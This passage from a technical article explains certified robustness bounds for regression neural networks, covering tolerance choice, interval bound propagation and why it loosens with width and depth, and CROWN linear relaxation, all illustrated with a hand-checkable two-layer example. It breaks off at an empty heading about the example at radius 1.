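# Certified robustness bounds for regression networks, from the input and from a hidden layer

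## What a robustness bound on a regression output states

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more real numbers rather than a class label. In automated driving, such a network may take a camera image and return the distance to the vehicle in front, or the position of the lane centre in pixels. Very small changes to the input, some of them invisible to a person, can change the output greatly, and an adversary can compute such changes. Given a trained network, an input and a limit on how far the input may move, a certified robustness bound is an interval proven to contain every output the network can then produce. The proof covers all of the infinitely many allowed changes, including those that were never tested.

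Research on such proofs has dealt mostly with classifiers, but regression outputs occur wherever a system measures or predicts a quantity. *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), from a collaboration between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. It listed the scalability of the tools among the open difficulties.

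### The network, the box and the cut

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Write a₀ = x for the input vector. Layer i multiplies the output of the layer before it by a weight matrix Wᵢ and adds a bias vector bᵢ, which gives the pre-activations

zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ.

Each layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), to each coordinate, which gives the activations aᵢ. The last layer omits the ReLU so that the output f(x) can be any real number. A ReLU is active when its pre-activation is positive, in which case it passes the value on unchanged, and it outputs zero when its pre-activation is negative. As long as no ReLU switches state, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and its range is easy to find. The difficulty comes from the unstable ReLUs, those whose pre-activations can be negative or positive within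 the allowed perturbations.

The usual perturbation changes each input coordinate independently by at most ε, the input radius. The allowed inputs form a box around x that contains every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j.

The perturbation can also enter further along. Choose a cut layer k. The prefix p consists of the layers up to and including k, the suffix s consists of the layers after it, and f(x) = s(p(x)). A hidden-layer perturbation leaves the input alone and changes each coordinate of p(x) by at most κ, the feature radius. The bound then concerns the outputs of s over this second box. With k = 0 the prefix is empty, and κ is simply ε. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, proposed a robustness criterion for regression with the layer as a free parameter. (Cheng's index counts the layer that receives the perturbed vector, so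 it equals k + 1 in the notation used here.)

An output interval [L, U] is sound if it contains every output that the allowed perturbations can produce. It may also contain values that no allowed perturbation produces, so the interval from minus to plus infinity is sound but useless. A good bound has small looseness, which is the amount by which [L, U] exceeds the exact range from the true minimum of the output to the true maximum. For a single output, the exact range is an interval without gaps because the network is continuous and the box is connected. A network with several outputs gets one interval for each, and these intervals do not show which values can occur together.

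### An example to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, one output and no biases:

W₁ = W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], W₃ = [2, −1].

Each hidden layer computes the sum and the difference of the two numbers it receives. At the input (2, 1), the first layer gives (3, 1), the second gives (4, 2), and the output is 2·4 − 2 = 6. The label, which is the value the output should have, is also 6, and deviations of up to 3 are acceptable. Cutting the network at k = 1 gives a prefix that maps (2, 1) to (3, 1) and the suffix s(h) = 2·max(0, h₁ + h₂) − max(0, h₁ − h₂).

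Now let ε = 0.5, so that x₁ runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Quantity | In terms of the input | At (2, 1) | Exact range over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, neuron 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 3 | [2, 4] |
| First layer, neuron 2 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | [0, 2] |
| Second layer, neuron 1 | 2x₁ | 4 | [3, 5] |
| Second layer, neuron 2 | 2x₂ | 2 | [1, 3] |
| Output | 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 6 | [3, 9] |

No pre-activation falls below zero, so every ReLU is active and the network equals 4x₁ − 2x₂ on the whole box. This function is linear, so its maximum and minimum are at corners of the box, with a maximum of 9 at (2.5, 0.5) and a minimum of 3 at (1.5, 1.5). The first layer's difference is zero at (1.5, 1.5), so any larger ε would make that ReLU unstable.

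The exact range [3, 9] is the same as the range of acceptable outputs. The interval [2, 10] would also be sound, but it is looser by 1 at each end, which makes it too wide to prove that the output deviates by at most 3. The example is therefore a rather strict test for methods that compute such intervals.

### Choosing a tolerance

A robustness proof for a classifier shows that the label stays the same, so the decision boundary supplies the threshold. Regression has no such threshold. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) observes that any change in the input must be expected to change the output, and finds it unclear how to adapt the provable defences built for classifiers. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) likewise notes that regression tasks have no natural margins. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted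 Models* (2019) parametrises the robustness of a classifier by ε alone, but uses a pair (ε, δ) for a regressor. Requiring zero deviation would admit only networks that are constant over the box, so someone has to choose a tolerance Δ, which can't be derived from the network.

Cheng gives two places from which Δ can come. One is the quality contract between a car maker and its supplier. The other is the labelling itself, since two people may give the same image slightly different numbers. In what Cheng describes as very preliminary experiments, two consecutive attempts to mark the centre of the car's own lane on one image, 1,280 pixels wide, commonly came out 10 pixels apart, especially when the labeller had little time. Ten pixels is less than one per cent of the width. Still, a tolerance below it would fail a network for disagreements no larger than those between two labels of the same picture.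 Labelling noise thus puts a practical floor under Δ, while a contract puts a ceiling on it, and if the ceiling lies below the floor, better labels have to come before any certificate. (Cheng also builds the tolerance into the training loss.)

A single Δ treats errors in both directions alike, but overestimating the distance to the vehicle in front is worse than underestimating it. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a set of slides on networks that serve as surrogates for other models, uses a separate lower limit l(x) and upper limit u(x). The property holds if l(x) ≤ f(x′) ≤ u(x) for every x′ in the box. The symmetric tolerance is the special case l(x) = y − Δ and u(x) = y + Δ, where y is the label.

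### Deviation from what?

With the tolerance fixed, the worst-case error that follows from an output interval is

E = max(|L − y|, |U − y|).

Checking the two endpoints is enough because the distance to y is always largest at one end of an interval. A certificate is a proof that E ≤ Δ, or equivalently that [L, U] lies within [y − Δ, y + Δ]. E is never smaller than the true worst error, but it is larger if the interval is loose. In the example, E = max(|3 − 6|, |9 − 6|) = 3, so the certificate holds.

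This definition measures the output's distance from the label. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) does the same, counting a perturbed input as adversarial once the output lies at least δ from the label y. Other work measures from the network's own prediction on the unperturbed input. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), which attacks regression models for steering, looks for a change in the image that moves the output by at least θ from that prediction. Measuring from the prediction is more practical because no label is available in operation. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026), which certifies a model by averaging its predictions over random noise, centres its guarantee on the prediction because the prediction can be computed at test time.

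*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) connects the two by assuming that y ≈ f(x). If the clean prediction is off by e = |f(x) − y|, and no allowed perturbation shifts it by more than D, then by the triangle inequality the error against the label is at most D + e, so the assumption can understate the worst-case error by at most e. If the label in the example were 7, the output would still shift by at most 3 from the prediction, and a prediction-centred certificate would still hold. But the worst-case error against the label would be max(|3 − 7|, |9 − 7|) = 4, and the label-centred certificate would fail.

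There is a further assumption in both versions, which is that the right answer stays put while the input moves. For noise in a camera sensor this is plausible. It is not when the change in the image reflects a change in the world, such as the car drifting sideways by a few centimetres. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a stable output need not be a correct one, since only the centre point of each region has a label. Their remedy starts from the states of the world instead of from the images. They take an idealised road and a camera whose sideways offset varies between −40 and 40 units (a unit is roughly five centimetres) and whose angle varies between −60 and 60 degrees, and they divide this space of positions into small tiles. For each tile they compute an interval [l, u] for the true value and an interval [l′, u′] for the network's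 output over all the images the camera could take there. The error on the tile is then at most

max(u′ − l, u − l′).

If the true value is a single number y, this becomes max(U − y, y − L), which always equals E. If the true value in the example could lie anywhere between 5 and 7, the bound would be max(9 − 5, 7 − 3) = 4. The bound may be pessimistic because it pairs the highest output with the lowest true value even if the two never occur at the same input. The larger drawback is that it requires a formula that turns every state of the world into an image. Yang and Rinard have one for a painted road under an empty sky. For a city street, a certificate around labelled images is more realistic, with a tolerance large enough to allow for some change in the true value.

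### Attack and certificate

An attack is a search through the box for an input with a bad output. Every output it finds is reachable, so the values found span an inner estimate of the exact range. A sound interval is an outer estimate:

[lowest found, highest found] ⊆ exact range ⊆ [L, U].

Suppose a tester tries (2.5, 1) and (2, 1.5) on the example network. The outputs are 8 and 5, which together with the clean output 6 give the inner estimate [5, 8]. This interval is well within the tolerance, but it leaves out the outputs 3 and 9. A gradient-based attack would go directly to the corner (2.5, 0.5), because the network is linear on this box. On a network with many unstable ReLUs, such a search can stop at a local optimum.

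An attack can refute robustness but cannot prove it. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) accordingly classifies the search for adversarial inputs as testing. If the interval extends beyond the tolerance, the network may still be robust, because the bound may be loose and no actual output may fall in the excess. Slides on verification from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, label this case "maybe robust". *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) notes that over-approximation can be severe enough to leave robustness undecided.

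Together, the inner and outer estimates limit how loose the outer one can be. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) uses such a pair for classifiers. The exact quantity is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm stays fast as networks grow. Verification therefore supplies an upper bound on it and an attack supplies a lower one. If the inner estimate is [5, 8] and the outer estimate is [2, 10], the upper end of the outer interval exceeds the true maximum by at most 2, and the lower end is below the true minimum by at most 3. A complete verifier removes the gap by computing the exact range. The methods that scale further mostly over-approximate, so they are sound but not complete, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes.

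Random sampling gives an inner estimate, even when it comes with a statistical guarantee. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to the inputs and estimate a threshold that the mean squared error stays below with a chosen probability. This threshold may be the right measure for a noisy sensor, but it is the wrong one for an adversary, because random noise will practically never hit the worst corner of a box with thousands of dimensions.

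A bound that is sound in theory can also become unsound when it is computed. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a validated theory from a validated implementation, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds, and a bound rounded inwards may exclude a reachable output. The paper's own program rounds outwards at each step. The paper studies the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. It treats an estimate that is too low as a more serious mistake than one that is too high, because a low estimate hides real danger, while a very loose upper bound raises so many false alarms that it becomes ineffective. In the example network, where the exact range touches the limits of the tolerance, a rounding error in the last digit could change the verdict.

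### What lies outside the proof

A certificate holds for one network, one centre point and one set of perturbations. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in the machine-learning conference paper *Position*, argue that users take the word "guarantee" to mean much more than this, and that certification may become security theatre. Their main objection is that a certificate does not show whether the prediction is right. A classifier that returns the same class for every input can have a certificate everywhere and still be worthless. Similarly, a regression network that outputs 6 for every input has an output interval of zero width at every ε, so every prediction-centred certificate holds. A label-centred certificate fails for this network at any data point whose label is further than Δ from 6. Regression with labels therefore has an advantage over the case Cullen and colleagues describe,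 but only on data that someone has already labelled.

Their complaint applies in full once the system is running, because the input that arrives may already have been manipulated. If an attacker turns (2, 1) into (2.5, 0.5), the example network returns 9. A box of radius 0.5 around this new input again contains no unstable ReLU, the output ranges over [6, 12], and the deviation from the prediction is at most 3. The wrong value 9 gets the same certificate as the right value 6 did. Cullen and colleagues add that published certificates help an attacker, who learns from them where not to search. They grant that partial protection is still protection, but worry that people who believe they have a guarantee stop looking for other defences. They support this claim about users more by analogy with privacy technology than by observation, but the mathematical limits hold whether or not it is true.

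One of these limits is the shape of the perturbation set. A bound for a box does not apply to other sets of similar size. In the example, the certificate covers the corners of the box, which lie at a straight-line distance of about 0.71 from the centre. But a shift of 0.70 in the direction in which the output rises fastest leads to roughly (2.63, 0.69), which is outside the box, and the output there is about 9.1, which is outside the tolerance. A box bound is even less applicable to rotations and translations of an image, which can change many pixels by large amounts while the picture looks almost the same to a person.

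*Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (Blum and Nguyen, 2026) addresses a different threat, tampering with the training data. It defines a range containing every value that a function of limited steepness could predict at a test point while agreeing with all but b of the training points. The range must be valid, which corresponds to soundness, and tight, which corresponds to zero looseness. In the paper's example, with three training points of which one may be corrupt, the range consists of two separate intervals, from −10 to −9 and from 9 to 10. This range reflects uncertainty about which function is right, whereas a bound on a trained network takes the function as given, even if corrupted training data has shaped it.

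A robustness bound also does not establish accuracy on new data. Cheng acknowledges that provably robust training gives a proof only for the training data points, and that even a perfect result on them is not enough to argue for quality on distant inputs within the car's intended operating conditions. If the method is fast enough, an engineer can compute an output interval for each new image as it arrives, but without a label the interval can only show how far the prediction might move.

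## Interval bounds carried from the input to the output

The simplest way to obtain a sound output interval is to compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. This is called interval bound propagation (IBP). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that IBP is faster but looser than two methods based on linear relaxation. IBP is still widely used, especially in training. For example, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use it to compute their upper bound on the worst-case loss in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

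### One layer at a time

Describe the box that enters a layer by its centre μ and its radius r, both vectors with one entry per neuron. At the input, μ = x and every entry of r equals ε. (For a perturbation at cut layer k, the same procedure starts from μ = p(x) with every entry of r equal to κ.) The affine part of the layer changes them as follows:

centre: μ → Wμ + b

radius: r → |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bias shifts the centre but does not change the radius. Subtracting the new radius from the new centre gives the lower endpoint l of each pre-activation, and adding it gives the upper endpoint u. Applying the ReLU to each endpoint gives the interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)], whose midpoint and half-width are the centre and radius for the next layer. The last layer has no ReLU, so its interval is [L, U].

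The proof of soundness takes two steps. Suppose that the true activations a lie in the box, so that |aⱼ − μⱼ| ≤ rⱼ for every j. Then, for neuron i of the next layer,

|(Wa + b)ᵢ − (Wμ + b)ᵢ| = |Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(aⱼ − μⱼ)| ≤ Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ = (|W|r)ᵢ,

so the true pre-activation lies in the computed interval. Because the ReLU never decreases, l ≤ z ≤ u implies max(0, l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ max(0, u), and the true activation lies in the next box. The perturbed input lies in the first box by assumption, so by induction the true output lies in the last one.

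The argument relies only on the ReLU being non-decreasing. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, therefore states the procedure for any non-decreasing activation function, including the sigmoid, and for convolutions and average pooling, which are affine maps.

Rounding outwards at each step ensures that the interval contains the output that exact arithmetic would give. But a deployed network returns a rounded output, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds the terms of each sum. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that if the hardware may use any correct order, then for some order and some input, the interval computed in that order misses an output that another order produces. The discrepancy is as small as rounding errors, so a small safety margin inside the tolerance would normally cover it, but a proof about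 the deployed system has to include that margin.

### The example network

In the two-input example, with x = (2, 1) and ε = 0.5, the procedure gives these values:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Computed interval | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | [2, 4] | [2, 4] |
| First layer, neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Second layer, neuron 1 | 4 | 2 | [2, 6] | [3, 5] |
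| Second layer, neuron 2 | 2 | 2 | [0, 4] | [1, 3] |
| Output | 6 | 6 | [0, 12] | [3, 9] |

The computed output interval is twice as wide as the exact range. It gives a worst-case error of 6, which exceeds the tolerance of 3, so interval propagation cannot certify the network even though the network is within its tolerance. For ε up to 0.5, the computed output radius is 12ε, which reaches 3 at ε = 0.25. The loose bound therefore halves the largest input radius that can be certified.

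At ε = 1 the ReLUs change some of the intervals. The first layer's pre-activation intervals are [1, 5] and [−1, 3], and the ReLU cuts the second to [0, 3], with centre 1.5 and radius 1.5. The second layer's pre-activation intervals are [1, 8] and [−2, 5], which the ReLU turns into [1, 8] and [0, 5]. The lower end of the output is 2·1 − 5 = −3 and the upper end is 2·8 − 0 = 16, so the bound is [−3, 16]. The exact range is [2, 12], with the minimum at (1, 1) and the maximum at (3, 0).

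The true pre-activation of the second neuron in the second layer ranges from 0 to 4 and never changes sign, but the interval [−2, 5] makes the neuron look unstable. Loose intervals can make stable ReLUs look unstable in this way, and any method that takes its list of unstable ReLUs from interval propagation has to handle the extra ones.

### How the dependence between neurons gets lost

At ε = 0.5 no ReLU is unstable under either the exact ranges or the computed intervals, so the ReLUs cannot be the cause of the looseness. The first layer cannot be the cause either, since its intervals are exact. A single neuron's interval is always exact for the box that enters its layer. The upper end occurs when every aⱼ with a positive weight is at its maximum and every aⱼ with a negative weight is at its minimum. But the signs of the weights differ between neurons, so different neurons reach their extremes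 at different corners of the box.

The first neuron of the first layer computes x₁ + x₂, which reaches its maximum of 4 only at (2.5, 1.5). The second computes x₁ − x₂, which reaches its maximum of 2 only at (2.5, 0.5). The next layer adds the two, and interval propagation adds their maximums to get an upper bound of 6, although x₂ cannot be 1.5 and 0.5 at the same time. The true sum is 2x₁, which is at most 5. Interval propagation keeps only the range of each neuron, not which input produced each value, so x₂ does not cancel.

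The first layer rotates the square of inputs by 45 degrees, flips it and enlarges it. The reachable pairs of activations form a diamond with corners (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The smallest upright box around this diamond has twice its area, so half of the box that enters the second layer is unreachable. The second layer also rotates its input box, and the procedure draws another upright box around the result. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues call this the wrapping effect in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024). The term comes from the numerical solution of differential equations with guaranteed error bounds, where enclosing the solution in a new box at every time step causes the same problem.

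If the network has no ReLUs, or if all of them stay active, a formula gives the whole loss. Such a network multiplies its input by the single matrix W_L···W₁, where L is now the number of weight layers. The two output radii are

exact: |W_L···W₁| r

interval: |W_L|···|W₁| r

The exact radius uses the absolute values of the entries of W₃W₂W₁, where terms of opposite sign can cancel. The interval radius uses |W₃||W₂||W₁|, where no terms cancel. In the example, W₃W₂W₁ = [4, −2], so the exact radius is (4 + 2)·0.5 = 3, while |W₃||W₂||W₁| = [6, 6], so the interval radius is (6 + 6)·0.5 = 6.

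All of this loss occurs between the first and second layers, because W₂W₁ is diagonal and leaves no terms to cancel in the last layer. The loss is avoidable here because the computed intervals for the hidden neurons have no negative lower bounds. This proves that all four ReLUs stay active or at exactly zero, so multiplying out the weights gives [3, 9]. With unstable ReLUs, this shortcut doesn't work and linear relaxation has to replace it.

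Interval propagation is exact, even with unstable ReLUs, if all the network's weights are non-negative. Every neuron then reaches its lower bound at the corner of the input box where all inputs are lowest, and its upper bound at the opposite corner. However, such a network can only compute functions that never decrease when an input increases. That may suit a few physical quantities, but it is too restrictive for estimating distance from a camera image.

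### Growth with width and depth

In larger networks, the interval radius can exceed the exact radius by much more than a factor of two. Consider a network of L weight layers without ReLUs, with n neurons in each hidden layer and independent weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is roughly how a network looks before training. The expected interval radius and the expected exact radius then follow from calculating the effect of one input coordinate on one output.

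The absolute value of a weight averages σ√(2/π). An entry of |W_L|···|W₁| sums over every path from the input to the output, and there are nᴸ⁻¹ of these paths, each with L weights on it. Its expected value is

nᴸ⁻¹ (σ√(2/π))ᴸ.

For the exact radius, follow the input coordinate through the signed matrices. After the first layer it has become a vector of n independent normal numbers. Write m for the average length of such a vector when the standard deviation is 1; for large n, m is close to √n. The first layer produces a vector of average length σm, and each further hidden layer multiplies the average length by σm again, because a fresh random matrix treats all directions alike. The last layer forms a weighted sum of the entries of this vector. Given the vector, the sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ times the vector's length, so its absolute value averages √(2/π) times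 that. The expected absolute value of an entry of W_L···W₁ is therefore

σ√(2/π) (σm)ᴸ⁻¹.

Dividing the first expression by the second gives

expected interval radius / expected exact radius = (n√(2/π) / m)ᴸ⁻¹ ≈ (√(2n/π))ᴸ⁻¹.

The interval is exact for a single layer, and each added layer multiplies the ratio of the interval's width to the true width by about √(2n/π). At n = 100 this factor is almost exactly 8, so the interval is about 500 times too wide for a network with four weight layers and about 260,000 times too wide for one with seven. The factor grows like √n because a sum of n absolute values grows like n, while a sum of n terms with random signs grows only like √n, since the terms largely cancel.

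Neither ε nor σ appears in the result. Smaller weights narrow the interval and the exact range by the same factor, so careful scaling at the start of training can keep the interval from exploding but cannot make it a better estimate of the exact range. For a certificate with a fixed tolerance, the absolute width also matters, so smaller weights do help, provided the network can still fit the data.

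The assumptions are strong. Training makes weights dependent on each other, layers have different widths, and real networks contain ReLUs. The formula also compares two averages, which differs from averaging the ratio over many random networks. Other derivations reach the same factor from different starting points, however. Krukowski and colleagues take random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. The exact box around the output then stays at √(2n/π) times the input radius no matter how many layers there are, while the interval box grows by that factor at every layer. (Their theorem is worded for orthogonal matrices in general, but it needs random ones, since the identity matrix is orthogonal and causes no growth at all.)

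*BernBRS* (2026) derives √(2d/π) for a single neuron with d inputs and normally distributed weights by comparing two measures of the size of the neuron's weights. The same calculation shows that if the inputs are spread uniformly over the box and d = 1,024, the neuron's output falls in the middle 9 per cent of its interval for all but about 6 in 100,000 inputs. The neuron does reach each end of its interval at a corner of the box, but the next layer's interval is computed as if all the neurons feeding it were at these rare extremes together, in whatever combination is worst.

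### Propagation tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the ratio. It defines the propagation tightness τ as the radius of the smallest box that contains all reachable outputs, divided by the radius that interval propagation gives. τ is 1 if the intervals are exact and close to 0 if they are much too wide. The example network has τ = 3/6 = 0.5.

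For a linear network with two weight layers and random normal weights, their ratio of expected radii is

τ(n) = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This is the exact reciprocal of n√(2/π)/m. At n = 500 it is about 0.056, so two layers already make the interval some 18 times too wide. For deeper networks Mao and colleagues prove that τ is at most τ(n) raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, where n is the smallest hidden width and the brackets round down. Their proof groups the layers in pairs and counts only the loss inside each pair. The path calculation above loses nothing between pairs, and for equal widths it gives the power L − 1 exactly. With seven layers of width 100, the published theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 8³ = 512 and the calculation gives 8⁶, or about 260,000.

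ReLUs slow the growth a little. With random weights, about half of the hidden neurons are inactive at any given input, and an inactive neuron passes on neither the perturbation nor the error. This reduces the effective width to n/2 and the factor from √(2n/π) to √(n/π), which at n = 100 is a drop from about 8 to 5.6. Mao and colleagues prove this reduction by √2 for two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of large width and very small boxes. In simulations on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they measured a reduction of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical value of 1.414.

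They also show that the intervals of a two-layer linear network are exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths connecting them through the hidden layer have the same sign. The example violates this condition, since x₂ reaches the first neuron of the second layer by one path of weight +1 and another of weight −1. The condition is severe because, if the combined matrix has d rows and d columns and no weights or entries are zero, the signs of one row and one column determine all the others. For d = 100, only 199 of the 10,000 signs can be chosen freely.

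### Trained networks

Training raises or lowers the tightness τ, depending on the method. For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure a local version of τ, which compares how fast the two boxes grow as the input box starts to expand from a point. Computing it requires no search over unstable ReLUs. On a small network for MNIST, it differed from the true tightness by at most 0.5 per cent for perturbations up to 0.05 and by 2.2 per cent at 0.1. The following values are for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε given as a fraction of the full brightness range.

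| Training method | τ at ε = 2/255 | Accuracy | τ at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| On intervals for a small part of the box | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| On intervals for the whole box | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

The network in the first row was trained to resist attacks, with no regard to provability. Its intervals are about a thousand times wider than necessary at the smaller ε, so interval propagation is practically useless for it. Training on the intervals themselves brings them to within about 25 per cent of the optimum, but the network then misclassifies more than a third of the clean images. The method in the middle row produces somewhat looser intervals and a more accurate network. At ε = 2/255 its certified accuracy is also higher, 57.7 against 51.3 per cent, but only because Mao and colleagues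 certified all the networks with a much more precise verifier. High tightness is therefore necessary only when intervals are used to prove robustness.

A theorem in the same work supports the direction of this effect by showing that, for linear networks, reducing the gap between the loss on the interval box and the ordinary loss also increases τ. The theorem assumes, among other things, that a single value of τ describes every input-output pair. Real networks satisfy this at best approximately, so the experiments are better evidence for the effect.

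After interval training, increasing the width also loosens the bounds far less than the theory for random weights suggests. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained on MNIST, a fourfold increase in width lowered τ only from 0.871 to 0.803. With random weights, the same change would have doubled the looseness factor at each of the six hidden layers, a 64-fold increase overall. The effect of depth was less regular. In interval-trained networks of 3 to 13 layers, τ fell up to 7 layers and then rose, while the proportion of training images that intervals could certify peaked at 7 layers. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper networks need such strong regularisation that they fit the data less well.

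All of these networks are classifiers. The definition of τ applies unchanged to a network with a single numerical output, but the measured values may not carry over. A classifier can work with a fairly flat function whose score jumps between classes, whereas a distance estimate has to vary steadily with the image.

### Functions that intervals cannot follow

If training can bring τ close to 1, does every task have a network whose intervals are good enough? Earlier work showed that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision, with intervals that are also precise. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, showed that this result does not extend to perfect precision.

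Interval propagation can give loose bounds even for |x|, which a network with one hidden layer computes as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). On the interval from 0.5 to 1, the second term is zero and the bounds are exact. The interval from −1 to 1 contains 0, where |x| changes from decreasing to increasing. Each term then ranges over [0, 1], so the computed result is [0, 2], although |x| never exceeds 1 on this interval. The upper bound is too large because interval propagation adds the maximums of the two terms, even though both terms cannot be positive for the same x.

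Mirman and colleagues study classifiers that take a single number as input and use the sign of the output as the class. In their first theorem, neighbouring points are 2 apart and their labels alternate between +1 and −1. A certificate must cover a box of radius α around each point, and neighbouring boxes would touch at α = 1. They prove that if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (with 2/α rounded up), interval propagation cannot certify all the boxes for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. With α = 0.5, the result applies to nine or more points. Some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on all these boxes, but interval propagation cannot prove it.

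As before, the proof compares the network's true slope near a given x with the rate at which the interval grows there. The true slope is the sum, over all active hidden neurons, of each neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. The interval's growth rate is the sum of the absolute values of these products. Each change of direction requires more neurons, and a neuron that becomes active as x increases stays active for every larger x, so the sum of absolute values grows with each change. The true slope can stay moderate because positive and negative products cancel.

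The second theorem concerns ReLU networks of any depth and shape, and needs only three points. It shows that no such network can be certified by interval propagation on every box inside each class's region, right up to the boundary between the classes. Near that boundary the output approaches zero, so even the slightest looseness gives an interval containing both positive and negative values. The encouraging results don't contradict this theorem, because approximation to any desired precision always leaves some looseness.

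The theorems are a reason for caution about interval bounds in regression, but they do not rule them out. An output of zero has no special role in regression, and a tolerance larger than the true worst-case error leaves room for some looseness. With one hidden layer and one input, the accumulation of absolute slopes affects any function with many turns, whether its output is a class score or a distance. More layers may avoid this, since the approximation results guarantee that suitable networks exist, but they do not guarantee that ordinary training finds one. There is also no known efficient way to convert an already trained network into a form suited to interval propagation. Mirman and colleagues cite a result showing that this conversion is NP-hard for arbitrary networks.

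## Linear bounds that keep track of the input

Interval propagation is loose on the example network because it does not track how each value depends on the input. Linear relaxation tracks this dependence by bounding each neuron from above and below with linear functions of the input, in which terms of opposite sign can cancel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN.

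### Two lines for each unstable ReLU

Suppose the pre-activation z of a neuron is known to lie in [l, u]. A stable ReLU, with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, is already linear on this range and adds no error. An unstable one, with l < 0 < u, has a kink inside its range, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

upper line: max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

lower line: max(0, z) ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and lies above the ReLU because the ReLU is convex. No other line that stays above the ReLU on this range is lower at any point in it, so the upper line has no parameter to choose. The lower line, αz, is sound for every α between 0 and 1, since αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. Each unstable neuron therefore has one free parameter, α.

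A slightly earlier method, Fast-Lin, fixed that number. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave both lines the slope u/(u − l), so that they enclose a parallelogram. CROWN usually picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. The area is

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2,

which is linear in α and therefore smallest at one of the two extremes. The rule is α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 1,024 neurons per layer, this raised the average certified input radius by 26 per cent over Fast-Lin, while the computing time went from 9 to 17 seconds per image.

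The same scheme works for smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, with tangents and chords in place of the two ReLU lines.

### Substituting back to the input

CROWN first writes the quantity it has to bound, such as the output, as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. For a lower bound, it replaces each activation with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each activation with a negative coefficient by its upper line. For an upper bound, it does the reverse. Either way, the result is a linear function of that layer's pre-activations. These are weighted sums of the activations one layer earlier, so CROWN multiplies out the weights, collects terms and repeats the replacement until the bound is a linear function of the input.

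The last step needs no optimiser. Over the box of radius ε around x, a linear function c·x′ + d has

maximum: c·x + d + ε Σⱼ|cⱼ|

minimum: c·x + d − ε Σⱼ|cⱼ|

Absolute values appear only here, after all the cancelling has taken place. Interval propagation takes them at every layer.

The lines require a range [l, u] for every hidden neuron, so CROWN runs the same substitution for each hidden layer in turn, then for the output. Because ε affects the output both directly and through these ranges, the largest ε that meets a given tolerance has no simple formula. Zhang and colleagues find this ε for classifiers by binary search, which also works with the condition E ≤ Δ.

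The example network has first-layer activations h₁ and h₂ and second-layer pre-activations v₁ = h₁ + h₂ and v₂ = h₁ − h₂. Its output is 2·max(0, v₁) − max(0, v₂). At ε = 0.5 every ReLU is stable, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and substituting back to the input gives 4x₁ − 2x₂, whose exact range is [3, 9]. CROWN therefore certifies the tolerance of 3 at ε = 0.5. This is twice the radius that intervals can certify, and the largest at which the network stays within its tolerance.

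### The example at ε = 1

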